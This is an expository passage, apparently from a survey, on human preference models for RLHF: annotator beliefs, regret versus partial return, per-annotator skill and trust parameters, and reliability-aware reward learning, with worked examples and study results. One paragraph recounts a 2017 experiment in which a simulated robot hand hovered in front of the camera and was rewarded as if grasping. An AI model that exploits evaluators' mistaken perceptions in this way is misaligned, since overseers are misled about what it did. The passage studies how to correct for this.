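| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | The reward collected during the clip |
| Regret | Σ Adv*(s_t, a_t) | How close each action came to the best one available |
| Belief-based | Σ Adv_b(s_t, a_t) | How good each action was, given how the annotator expects the AI to act |

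Partial return is the usual assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model, in which regret is the negative of the score in the table. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the optimal policy with b, the policy the annotator believes the AI will follow after training.

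If every action has a certain result, the advantage of one step is r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). When these are added up over a clip, the values in the middle cancel and leave

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(end state) − V(start state).

The regret and belief-based scores therefore equal the partial return plus the change in V, the AI's expected future return. V is based on optimal play in the regret score and on the play that the annotator expects in the belief-based score.

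If two clips start from the same state and both run to the end of the task, annotators have no future steps to judge, so all three models predict the same choice. This is the case in ordinary RLHF, where annotators compare two complete answers to a single prompt. The differences between the models matter when a conversation will continue or when annotators judge a long task partway through.

### A choice between two roads

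Suppose a car has to reach a town. Each minute of driving has a reward of −1, arriving has a reward of 10, and going over a cliff ends the drive with a reward of −10. An annotator compares two clips, each showing the first two minutes after the same fork in the road. In one, the car takes a cliff road and ends up one minute from the town. In the other, it takes an inland road and ends up three minutes away.

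Both clips have a partial return of −2. With optimal driving, the rest of the cliff road is worth −1 + 10 = 9 and the rest of the inland road is worth −3 + 10 = 7. If the annotator believes that the car has a 20% chance of steering over the edge in its last minute, the rest of the cliff road is worth only −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 5, while the rest of the inland road is still worth 7.

| Model | Value of cliff road's end state | Value of inland road's end state | Score gap | Chance of choosing the cliff road |
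|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | ignored | ignored | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 9 | 7 | 2 | 88% |
| Belief-based | 5 | 7 | −2 | 12% |

The reward is the same in every row. The belief-based annotator switches to the inland road when they believe the chance of a crash is above 10%. A developer who assumes the regret model would misread that choice as a sign that the annotator doesn't mind a longer drive, when the annotator only doubts the car's ability to avoid a crash.

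### Evidence that annotators look ahead

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with people who guided a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step cost a small amount that depended on the road. The researchers taught participants these rewards as sums of money, then showed them pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

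Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 on held-out data, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. This is good evidence that people look ahead, but it doesn't show that they assume optimal driving, because someone who expected decent driving would also prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

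When two clips have equal length, comparing them by partial return also cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because both clips gain the same amount. The constant is harmless when annotators compare single answers, but it can change the best policy in a task that the AI can end early or late. In the road example, adding 2 to the reward for each minute turns −1 into +1, and the best policy is then to drive around forever. Comparisons scored by regret can reveal this error because the constant changes which actions are optimal. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons between all clips of a given length identify which policies are optimal.

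Regret is harder to use than partial return because the optimal values change whenever the estimated reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which avoids this problem by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The paper also notes that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler.

### Whether beliefs about ability change choices

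Dandekar and colleagues tested the belief-based idea with an experiment on self-driving cars. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, and both clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. One clip showed a faster maneuver, such as overtaking on a single-lane road, that could be dangerous if the car executed it imperfectly, while the other showed the car waiting behind the slower vehicle. Participants gave graded preferences and stated their confidence.

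The researchers removed everyone who failed attention checks, which left 146 people, and then randomly dropped a few to get 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers that the person was extremely confident about. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons).

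The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the researchers call small. It is the chance that a random person from the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random person from the safe group, minus the chance of the reverse. Without ties, 0.31 means odds of roughly two to one that the person from the crash group was more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one).

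Because assignment was random and everyone saw the same clips, the difference suggests that the videos changed people's choices. Neither partial return nor regret predicts this if the reward is fixed. But a video of a crash may also make people care more about crashes, which would be a change in the reward rather than in beliefs about the car. GPT-4 rated participants' written comments as more negative about the car after the crash video, but their values may have changed too.

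The filtering is another weakness, because it removed 44% of participants and the videos could have affected which answers people felt extremely confident about. The study also did not fit the belief-based formula to the choices, so it provides stronger evidence that beliefs matter than that this equation is correct.

### Which belief an annotator should hold

If annotators' beliefs affect their choices, a developer has to decide what annotators should believe. Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief as one that would lead an annotator to label a given set of clip pairs in the way that leads to the best policy training can produce. If comparisons are unlimited and free of error, and the AI can learn and carry out the optimal policy, annotators should assume optimal play. If the AI is limited, they should judge by the best it can achieve.

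They also prove that if a wrong belief makes the annotator's estimate of one action's value in one state differ from the ideal by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The proof assumes single-step clips, error-free choices, and a policy that can store a separate action for each state and follows every comparison.

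The bound is loose. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but in the road example, where γ = 1, an annotator who wrongly trusted a car with a 20% crash rate would reduce the car's return by only 2. The paper extends the bound to several errors by using the largest one, but the proof omits the case where errors add up. An annotator who overrates one action by 2 and underrates its alternative by 2 could choose an action that is worse by almost 4.

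A simulation tested the idea with a limited AI on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The AI made a random move with a fixed probability, and simulated annotators assumed a value for that probability, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training on 100 random trajectories.

| Random moves the annotator assumes | AI makes 0% | AI makes 10% | AI makes 30% | AI makes 50% |
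|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the AI made 10% random moves, assuming perfect play gave a better result than the correct belief, and in the 30% column the correct belief's advantage over that assumption was within the margin of error. Results didn't worsen steadily as beliefs moved away from the truth. For example, when the AI made 50% random moves, assuming 10% was worse than assuming none. The experiment shows that assuming optimal play can worsen results, but it gives weaker support to the rule that a more accurate belief always helps.

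Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about an AI's known limitations, or periodically showing them its latest behaviour during training. Neither removes the main difficulty, that nobody knows before training how capable the AI will be afterwards.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Another approach is to let annotators hold any beliefs and correct for those beliefs when estimating the reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(end state), where V is what the annotator believes the end state is worth. The method uses the comparisons to estimate r and V separately. If both clips start in the same state and actions have deterministic results, it makes the same predictions as the belief-based model.

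Their example is a robot on a grid with treasure to its right. An annotator wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot out on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A system that uses the regret model and the true layout would infer that the left edge itself has a high reward. With bootstrapped return, V accounts for the mistake, so the estimated reward still favours only the treasure, and a robot trained on it would go right.

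The data can separate the reward from V because V cancels when two clips end in the same state, so choices between such clips depend only on the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, any reward that together with some V explains preferences between all possible clips also ranks complete futures correctly. The first assumption is that a reward function can express the annotator's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the annotator judges each clip by imagining how it continues, always with the same picture of the AI and its environment, in which no clip permanently affects the future. A fatal crash would violate the second assumption unless the task restarts afterwards.

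If the approach works in practice, annotators would not need accurate beliefs about the AI's abilities. In the road example, V would represent their doubts about the car, and the car would learn during training whether it could handle the cliff road.

### Beliefs about what the AI has done

Annotators can also be wrong about what a clip shows. In a 2017 experiment, people were meant to reward a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and they rewarded it because they thought it was grasping the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes assigning such feedback to the behaviour the annotator believed had occurred. The reward would then go to grasping, which is what the annotator wanted.

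In their model, people value behaviour for its features. Let w_k be the weight a person gives to feature k, f_k(y) the degree to which behaviour y really has that feature, and b_k(y) the degree to which the annotator believes it does. Then

true score of y = Σ w_k · f_k(y), and annotator's score of y = Σ w_k · b_k(y).

Only the weights are unknown. The developer must know the full list of features, the true strength of each one in any behaviour, and the strength the annotator perceives in everything they see. The developer may also know some restrictions on the weights.

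Even with all this knowledge, some ambiguity can remain. If the weights change by amounts v_k such that Σ v_k · b_k(y) = 0 for every behaviour y the annotator judged, the feedback stays exactly the same, but the true score of any behaviour y changes by Σ v_k · f_k(y). The ambiguity is the set of all such changes in the true scores that the known restrictions allow. It vanishes if the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of the feature lists the annotator perceived in the examples.

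Lang and Forré illustrate this with code that has four relevant features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The feature strengths below are theirs. The scores assume weights of −5, −2, 1 and 3.

| Code block | Features the annotator perceives | Annotator's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
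| 5 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 |

Block 4 really has the features (1, 0, 0, 1), but the annotator missed its vulnerability. From the first four blocks alone, a system that assumed the annotator had seen everything would calculate a weight of 0 for vulnerabilities. A system with the correct belief model would leave that weight undetermined, since the annotator never noticed a vulnerability in them. This second system could still learn a reward that favours vulnerable code, because the data don't rule this out.

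In block 5, the annotator notices the vulnerability and gives a score of −2, so the weight must be −2 − 3 = −5. The system can then correct the score of block 4 from 3 to −2, even though the annotator never noticed the mistake. Annotators therefore don't have to catch every vulnerability, but they must catch some, and the developer must know which ones they missed.

The calculation uses numerical scores, but comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, which can create further ambiguity. For example, if block 3 were missing, every remaining block would have a validity of 1. Changing the weight of validity would then shift all the annotator's scores equally, so comparisons could not determine that weight.

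Nobody has an exact list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré also consider substitute models. A substitute covers the true belief model if it can represent every combination of true scores and feedback that the true model can. If it also leaves no ambiguity, it gives the true scores. They suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the features. A version of the same model with human-like blind spots would stand in for the annotator. This version could be the model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable checkpoint.

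One would fit the weights to the feedback using the annotator-like version's representations, then apply them to the capable version's. The proposal is speculative, and the paper reports no experiments with it. One obstacle is that a model told to imitate a person may still represent the truth internally, even when its output repeats the person's mistake. Its representations would then contain the vulnerability the annotator missed, and the system would again attribute the good score to vulnerable code.

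## Adding a skill parameter for each annotator

Two annotators who want the same thing from a response can still differ in how reliably they pick the better one. The plain Bradley-Terry model ignores this difference. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, study a model in which each annotator s has a skill parameter β_s that multiplies the reward gap:

P(annotator s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s · (r(A) − r(B)))

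If A is better than B by a gap of 2, the model gives these probabilities:

| Skill β | Chance of choosing A | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | Follows the plain Bradley-Terry model |
| 0.25 | 62% | Slightly better than guessing |
| 0 | 50% | Guesses |
| −0.5 | 27% | Tends to pick the worse option |
| −1 | 12% | Reverses the plain model |

A positive β is the inverse of the spread of an annotator's errors. A negative β could mean that the annotator misread the instructions or wants to spoil the data. The parameter can also describe a type of feedback.

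### Earlier models of unreliable annotators

The idea comes from crowdsourcing, where companies pay many strangers small sums for simple judgements. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, gives each worker a probability q of reporting their judgement honestly and 1 − q of reporting its reverse:

P(A preferred to B) = q · σ(gap) + (1 − q) · σ(−gap)

In Crowd-BT, an annotator with q = 0.9 picks the better option at most 90% of the time, even when the choice is obvious. In the skill model, the accuracy of any annotator with a positive β approaches 100% as the gap between the options grows. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who make careless mistakes on easy and hard pairs alike, while the skill parameter suits those who have trouble seeing small differences.

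FactorBT (2019) adds a cause for the errors by assuming that, with some probability, the worker ignores quality and responds to an irrelevant feature, such as which item is on the left of the screen. In 2020, Jin and colleagues proposed a model with the same formula that Shejole and colleagues used in 2026, including negative skill values for adversarial workers. The 2026 paper mainly adds a faster way to estimate the model.

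### How skill changes the weight of a vote

Suppose the gap between A and B is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and three annotators judge the pair independently. Ann has a skill of 1, Ben 0.25 and Cara −0.5. Ann prefers A, while Ben and Cara prefer B.

An annotator with skill β chooses A with probability σ(2β) if A is better and σ(−2β) if B is better. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 2β, so a choice of A adds 2β to the log-odds that A is better, and a choice of B subtracts 2β.

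| Annotator | Skill | Choice | Change in log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | A | +2 |
| Ben | 0.25 | B | −0.5 |
| Cara | −0.5 | B | +1 |

The total is 2.5, which gives a probability of σ(2.5) = 0.92 that A is better, although the majority chose B. The plain model, with a skill of 1 for everyone, would give a total of 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 and a probability of 0.12. Cara's vote for B counts in favour of A because she usually picks the worse option.

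### Estimating rewards and skills together

If either the annotators' skills or the rewards were known, estimating the other would be an ordinary logistic regression. In practice both are unknown and the model multiplies them together, so the likelihood can have several peaks.

Shejole and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. The hidden quantities here are a mathematical device, one Pólya-Gamma variable ω for each comparison. This is a positive random number with a useful property. If η = β_s · (r(winner) − r(loser)), then

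σ(η) = ½ · e^(η/2) · (the average of e^(−ωη²/2) over ω).

For a fixed ω, the logarithm of the comparison's contribution is η/2 − ωη²/2 plus a constant. This is a parabola in η, so simple algebra gives its peak.

1. Set every reward to 0 and every skill to 0.8.
2. In the E-step, calculate η for each comparison from the current estimates and replace ω with its expected value, κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or ¼ if η is 0.
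3. In the M-step, hold the rewards fixed and set each skill to β_s = Σd / (2Σκd²). The sums run over that person's comparisons, and d is the current reward of the option they chose minus that of the option they rejected.
4. Still in the M-step, hold the skills fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards.
5. Alternate between the two halves of the M-step, then return to the E-step. Stop when the likelihood no longer improves.

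In the linear equations, each item's reward is a weighted average over its comparisons. Each comparison has weight β²κ and contributes the other item's reward, plus 1/(2βκ) if the item won or minus 1/(2βκ) if it lost. Choices by an annotator who guesses (β = 0) have no weight, and a win awarded by an annotator with negative β lowers the item's reward.

Suppose an annotator has judged ten pairs, each with an estimated reward gap of 1, and chose the higher-reward option in eight. Then Σd = 8 − 2 = 6. At the starting skill of 0.8, κ is 0.237, so the updated skill is 6 / (2 × 10 × 0.237) = 1.26. With the rewards held fixed, the next two updates give 1.36 and 1.38, and the skill converges to 1.39, where σ(1.39) = 0.8 matches the observed 80%. The paper defines skill as lying between −1 and 1, but this update does not enforce that range.

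Ten judgements are weak evidence, so the implementation adds a penalty that pulls each skill towards 0. With the default setting, the annotator in the example gets a skill of 0.90 instead of 1.39. Someone with the same record over 1,000 judgements would get 1.38. The algorithm therefore treats a person with few judgements as close to a guesser, even if most people in the pool are good.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood rises with each round, though it may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. They also prove that each M-step comes close to its best solution, but under conditions that real data would rarely meet. All rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which keeps every choice probability between 45% and 55%. The number of comparisons must also be a large multiple of the number of annotators times the number of items, yet no annotator's comparisons may form a loop, which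 limits each annotator to at most K − 1 different pairs among K items.

### Why scale and skill cannot be separated

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of skill and reward gap. If one multiplies all rewards by c and divides all skills by c, every probability stays the same. The example above has infinitely many equivalent versions, including these:

| Gap | Ann's skill | Ben's skill | Cara's skill | Skill × gap |
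|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 2, 0.5, −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 2, 0.5, −1 |
| −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 2, 0.5, −1 |

Even with unlimited comparisons, we could not tell which row is true. The plain model avoids this problem by fixing everyone's skill at 1. Shejole and colleagues instead fix the scale of the rewards. After each EM round, they subtract the average reward from every reward, then divide the results by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. They multiply the skills by that root mean square, so the probabilities don't change.

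The ratio of two annotators' skills doesn't depend on c, because c cancels, so Ann is four times as skilled as Ben in every row. But skills can't be compared across datasets. If the items in a second dataset are half as far apart in quality, the normalisation scales their rewards up to the usual size and halves everyone's skill. The scale of the reward is therefore a convention, and a developer who trains a language model on the reward has to choose the KL weight τ to match it.

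The normalisation also does not fix the sign. In the last row, B is the better option, Ann and Ben are unreliable, and Cara is reliable. In practice, the starting skill of 0.8 determines the sign, because the rewards are first estimated as if every choice were honest. If most choices are honest, the estimate starts with the right sign.

### Results with real and simulated workers

Shejole and colleagues tested the method on two crowdsourced datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers chose the older face in 250,249 comparisons among 9,150 photographs. In the Passage dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of how difficult 472 texts were to read. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the estimated rewards rank correctly.

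| Method | FaceAge | Passage | Running time on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% | 7 s |

The new method gains only 0.2 percentage points over the plain model on FaceAge, and Crowd-BT beats it on Passage. The gain on FaceAge is probably small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age differences. The method is about twelve times faster than Jin and colleagues' method, which uses the same formula and is almost exactly as accurate.

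The researchers then added simulated spammers to FaceAge, up to 44% of all annotators. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed the correct answer. The skill-based methods were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while the plain model's ranking became much worse. An annotator who always picks the left option gets a skill near 0 as long as the better item appears equally often on each side.

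The paper also reports simulations with skills drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The plain model did poorly because honest and reversed choices mostly cancelled out, while the skill-based methods did well. It is unclear how, because with equal numbers of honest and reversing workers, the data fit the true ranking and its reverse equally well. The paper also reports that negative starting skills work as well as positive ones, although by symmetry they should produce the reversed ranking. The evaluation must have chosen the ranking's direction by some means other than the normalisation.

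The plain model was more accurate when comparisons were scarce and no simulated worker had negative skill. With 500 workers and 2,000 comparisons, the skill model has only four judgements from which to estimate each worker's skill. The paper has no experiments with language models. Its model assigns a separate score to each item on a fixed list, so it can't score a response that nobody has compared.

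### Learning when to flip a label

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the same formula with a neural network as the reward model, so the model can score new behaviour. They call the skill parameter trust. During training, an expert who agrees with the current reward tends to gain trust, while a guesser's trust tends to move towards 0. The trust of someone who consistently disagrees becomes negative, which flips their labels. To fix the scale, they divide all trust values by the largest one in absolute terms instead of rescaling the rewards.

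The sign has to come from somewhere else, and if it is wrong, an AI trained on the reversed reward would pursue the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of 0 for everything and equal trust in everyone. This makes the first training step close to a plain Bradley-Terry fit, in which the larger group of experts sets the direction of the reward. Later steps increase the trust placed in people who agree with that direction.

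They tested this with simulated experts whose choices followed the model's formula. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward pointed the right way.

| Experts | Reward starts at 0 | Reward starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversing | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversing | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered those who reversed their labels. It was near chance when the two groups were equal in size and failed when the reversing experts were the majority. An expert who reversed labels only some of the time got a trust value near 0 or slightly above it, so the system mostly ignored their labels instead of flipping them.

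Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots on four control tasks, using feedback from mostly reliable experts. Their method outperformed PEBBLE, a standard system that weights all feedback equally. When one expert reversed every preference, it also outperformed two systems designed to resist individual wrong labels.

Each expert in these tests judged a separate set of pairs, as is common in RLHF. The paper's proof that the data determines relative trust requires experts to have some pairs in common. Without shared pairs or a shared reward model, one could double the score gaps in one expert's pairs and halve that expert's trust without affecting anyone else. In the experiments, only the neural network links the experts, by scoring all their pairs with the same parameters. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that this helps training but doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

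### Confusion matrices instead of a single number

A single skill value can't describe an annotator who is otherwise accurate but calls too many ties. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a confusion matrix, an approach Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. The matrix has a row for each true preference (A, tie or B) and a column for each answer, and each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that answer when that preference is the true one. An annotator who calls too many ties has high values in the tie column.

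Estimation again uses EM. The E-step calculates the probability of each possible truth for a pair by multiplying that truth's overall frequency by the matrix entries for the annotators' answers. The M-step updates each annotator's matrix by counting how often they gave each answer, weighted by those probabilities. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of a correct answer.

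The matrix does not include the reward gap, so it assigns an annotator the same chance of error on an obvious pair as on a close one, unless the close one counts as a tie. The method also needs several judgements per pair, while the skill model can learn from one judgement per pair if the reward model links the pairs.

Unlike Shejole and colleagues, Huang and colleagues tested their method on language models. They discarded pairs for which a tie was the most probable true label, and gave the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agreed. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. Each figure is the share of answers judged better than those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

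| Training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators weighted equally | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| The same, without the least confident judgements | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Estimated reliability | 46.6% | 38.3% |

Removing the judgements that annotators were unsure about was enough to produce about half of the improvement on Arena-Hard, but a much smaller share of it on AlpacaEval 2. Not every model improved, and the Arena-Hard score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a stronger model, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

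The reliability estimates call for some caution. The lowest scores on MultiPref came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each of six judgement positions in the record as if it were a person. The method still improved most results on this dataset, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing who is reliable.

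### Shrinking estimates towards the average

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals directly with the problem of small samples. The data consists of ratings from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons, and the model for rater j is

rating = a_j · (reward) + b_j + error.

The slope a_j describes how widely the person spreads their ratings, and the offset b_j how generous they are. Raj first estimates both from each person's own ratings and then moves them towards the population average:

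final estimate = w · (own estimate) + (1 − w) · (population average), where w = D / (D + V).

D is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 6, a new rater's own estimate is 10, D is 4 and V is 12. Then w = 0.25, and the final estimate is 7. With ten times as many ratings, V would fall to 1.2, w would rise to 0.77, and the estimate would be 9.1.

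On PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of language models, Raj fitted this model to 1,394 raters. The typical error in predicting a person's ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Part of the improvement remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information, because some people give higher ratings than others.

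The method can't improve predictions of which response a person prefers. As long as the slope is positive, the response with the higher reward also has the higher predicted rating, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without shrinkage. The offset would cancel in a comparison. The slope alone doesn't measure skill, since a person who spreads their ratings twice as widely and makes errors twice as large chooses no better than before.

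Shejole and colleagues shrink uncertain skill estimates towards 0, which treats new annotators as if they were guessing at random. Shrinking the estimates towards the average skill would treat new annotators as typical, which seems more reasonable unless spammers keep opening new accounts.

### Choosing whom to ask

Once a system has estimates of skill, it can use them to decide who should judge the next pair. Freedman and co-authors study this problem, which they call active teacher selection. Liu and colleagues describe the general approach as choosing the pair and the annotator together to make the answer as informative as possible. According to Hosseini and colleagues, earlier work by Barnett and co-authors assumed the skills were known, while Freedman and co-authors let the system infer the annotators' characteristics as it goes.

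If a pair's gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the information gain from one annotator is 1 − h(σ(2β)) bits, where h is the binary entropy. Ann would provide 0.47 bits, Ben 0.04 and Cara 0.16. Cara is more useful than Ben, even though she is usually wrong and he is usually right. The formula gives the same result for β and −β, so an annotator's usefulness depends on how consistent they are, provided the system has the sign of β right.

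A less skilled annotator is sometimes the better one to ask. When A is clearly better and we want to know by how much, the information from a choice is proportional to β² · σ(βg) · (1 − σ(βg)), where β is the annotator's skill and g is the gap. At a gap of 4, this is 0.018 for a skill of 1 and 0.026 for a skill of 0.5. The more skilled annotator would choose A almost every time, while the other's occasional errors give more information about the size of the gap.

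These calculations assume that the skills are already known. A system that is still learning them has to use some questions to estimate them, preferably questions about pairs that other people have also judged. If it gives someone a skill near 0 after a few unlucky answers and stops asking them, it will never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

### Low skill or different values

The main objection to skill parameters is that they assume everyone is trying to judge by the same reward. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer concise answers by a gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer detailed answers by the same gap. The skill model fits this perfectly with a reward gap of 1 in favour of concise answers, a skill of 1 for the majority and a skill of −1 for the minority. It would fit the same values if everyone preferred concise answers but 30% deliberately reported the opposite of their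 judgments, because the data would be identical.

The minority fares worse under the skill model than under the plain model. About 59% of all choices would favour concise answers, so the plain model would estimate a gap of 0.37, and the minority would at least reduce the majority's influence. The skill model estimates a gap of 1, because it counts each minority annotator's choice of a detailed answer as evidence for concise ones.

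Partial disagreement is easier to detect. Suppose half of the pairs differ in accuracy, which everyone values, and half differ in length, where a minority disagrees with the majority. Someone in the minority would agree with the majority's ranking about half the time and get a skill near 0, like a guesser. But this person's answers would resemble those of others in the minority, and would be much more stable than a guesser's if the same pairs were shown again. A single skill parameter can't separate the two cases, but repeated questions or a model with several reward functions could.

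Whether it is right to give such people less weight depends on why the developer is asking them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the public, not because it is likely to be correct.

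Skill parameters fit well when annotators judge on the developer's behalf. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Skill parameters also fit well when annotators judge matters of fact. In FaceAge, for example, each photographed person has an actual age, and some people guess it better than others.

When annotators provide evidence about a community's views, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. Discounting people who click at random still makes sense, because their labels reveal nothing about anyone's views, but flipping the labels of consistent dissenters would falsify the result. If annotators have authority, discounting them for disagreeing takes away the independence their authority depends on. Coyne makes this argument about removing outliers and averaging away minority views, and it applies more strongly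 to a method that counts people's votes for the opposite side.

Huang and colleagues respond to a version of this concern by writing that their "true preference" is a statistical summary of conflicting judgements and need not be objectively correct. But the method still assigns lower reliability to people who depart from the summary, and so gives their judgement less weight. Hosseini and colleagues' method requires a reliable majority, which has a similar effect. That assumption can be true or false on questions of fact, but on questions of value the method simply defines the majority as reliable.

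Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities of a response. The skill parameter could then apply to judgements about whether a medication dose is correct but not to judgements about how a chatbot should handle a political controversy, for which Coyne recommends the authority model. Another safeguard would be to estimate skill only from questions with known answers and apply the estimate to other questions. This requires the test questions that Shejole and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it works only if people who are good at one kind of question are equally good at other kinds.

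## Skill that varies from question to question

An experienced nurse may catch a wrong dosage at once and miss a bug in a Python script. The same nurse may also miss the dosage if it appears in the ninth paragraph of a long answer. A skill parameter that belongs only to the annotator has the same value in all of these cases. The obvious extension makes it depend on the annotator s, the prompt x and both responses:

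P(annotator s prefers A to B) = σ(β(s, x, A, B) · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

A developer who already knows β for each judgement can fit the rewards by ordinary maximum likelihood. Otherwise the developer has to use the same votes to estimate both how much better one response is and how well people could tell, and the votes don't contain enough information for both.

### Adding expected reliability to the formula

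Reward models often give too much weight to length or to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, trace much of this to annotators who lack the knowledge or resources to judge a response, or who have cognitive biases. Their remedy, reliability-aware preference learning, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback can be expected to match their own true preferences. A judgement is unreliable if the annotator would take it back after learning more, so someone with unusual values can still be perfectly reliable.

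The most direct way to use such an expectation is as the β in the formula above. Suppose an accurate response is worth 2 more than an inaccurate one, and a detailed response is worth 1 more than a brief one. Annotators can easily see detail, so β is 1 for pairs that differ only in detail. They find accuracy hard to check, so β is 0.25 for pairs that differ only in accuracy. The log-odds of picking the better response, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of picking it to the chance of picking the other, are then 1 × 1 = 1 for detail and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for accuracy. Annotators therefore pick the better response 73% of the time when the pair differs in detail and 62% of the time when it differs in accuracy.

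The plain model uses these log-odds as the rewards. Detail is then worth 1 and accuracy 0.5, so a long false answer scores 0.5 more than a short true one. A model with the correct β divides the 0.5 for accuracy by 0.25 and recovers its true value of 2, so the short true answer scores 1 more than the long false one.

Lowering β is different from giving unreliable judgements less weight in the fit, as Huang and colleagues do for pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. If a developer counted every accuracy pair at a quarter of its usual weight, the best estimate for accuracy would still be 0.5, because 62% of the votes would still favour the accurate response. Lower weight reduces a judgement's influence where it conflicts with other data, while a lower β makes the same judgement evidence of a larger gap.

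The correction depends on the developer supplying the right β. In the example, the estimated value of accuracy is 0.5 divided by the assumed β, so it would be 1 if the developer assumed 0.5, and 5 if they assumed 0.1.

Singhal and colleagues tested their adjustment in a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback. They report that the resulting preference models gave more weight to characteristics such as factuality than models trained with existing methods. The change is in the intended direction, but assuming a low β for factual questions raises the weight on factuality even if that β is wrong. A better test would compare the adjusted rewards with what well-informed people prefer.

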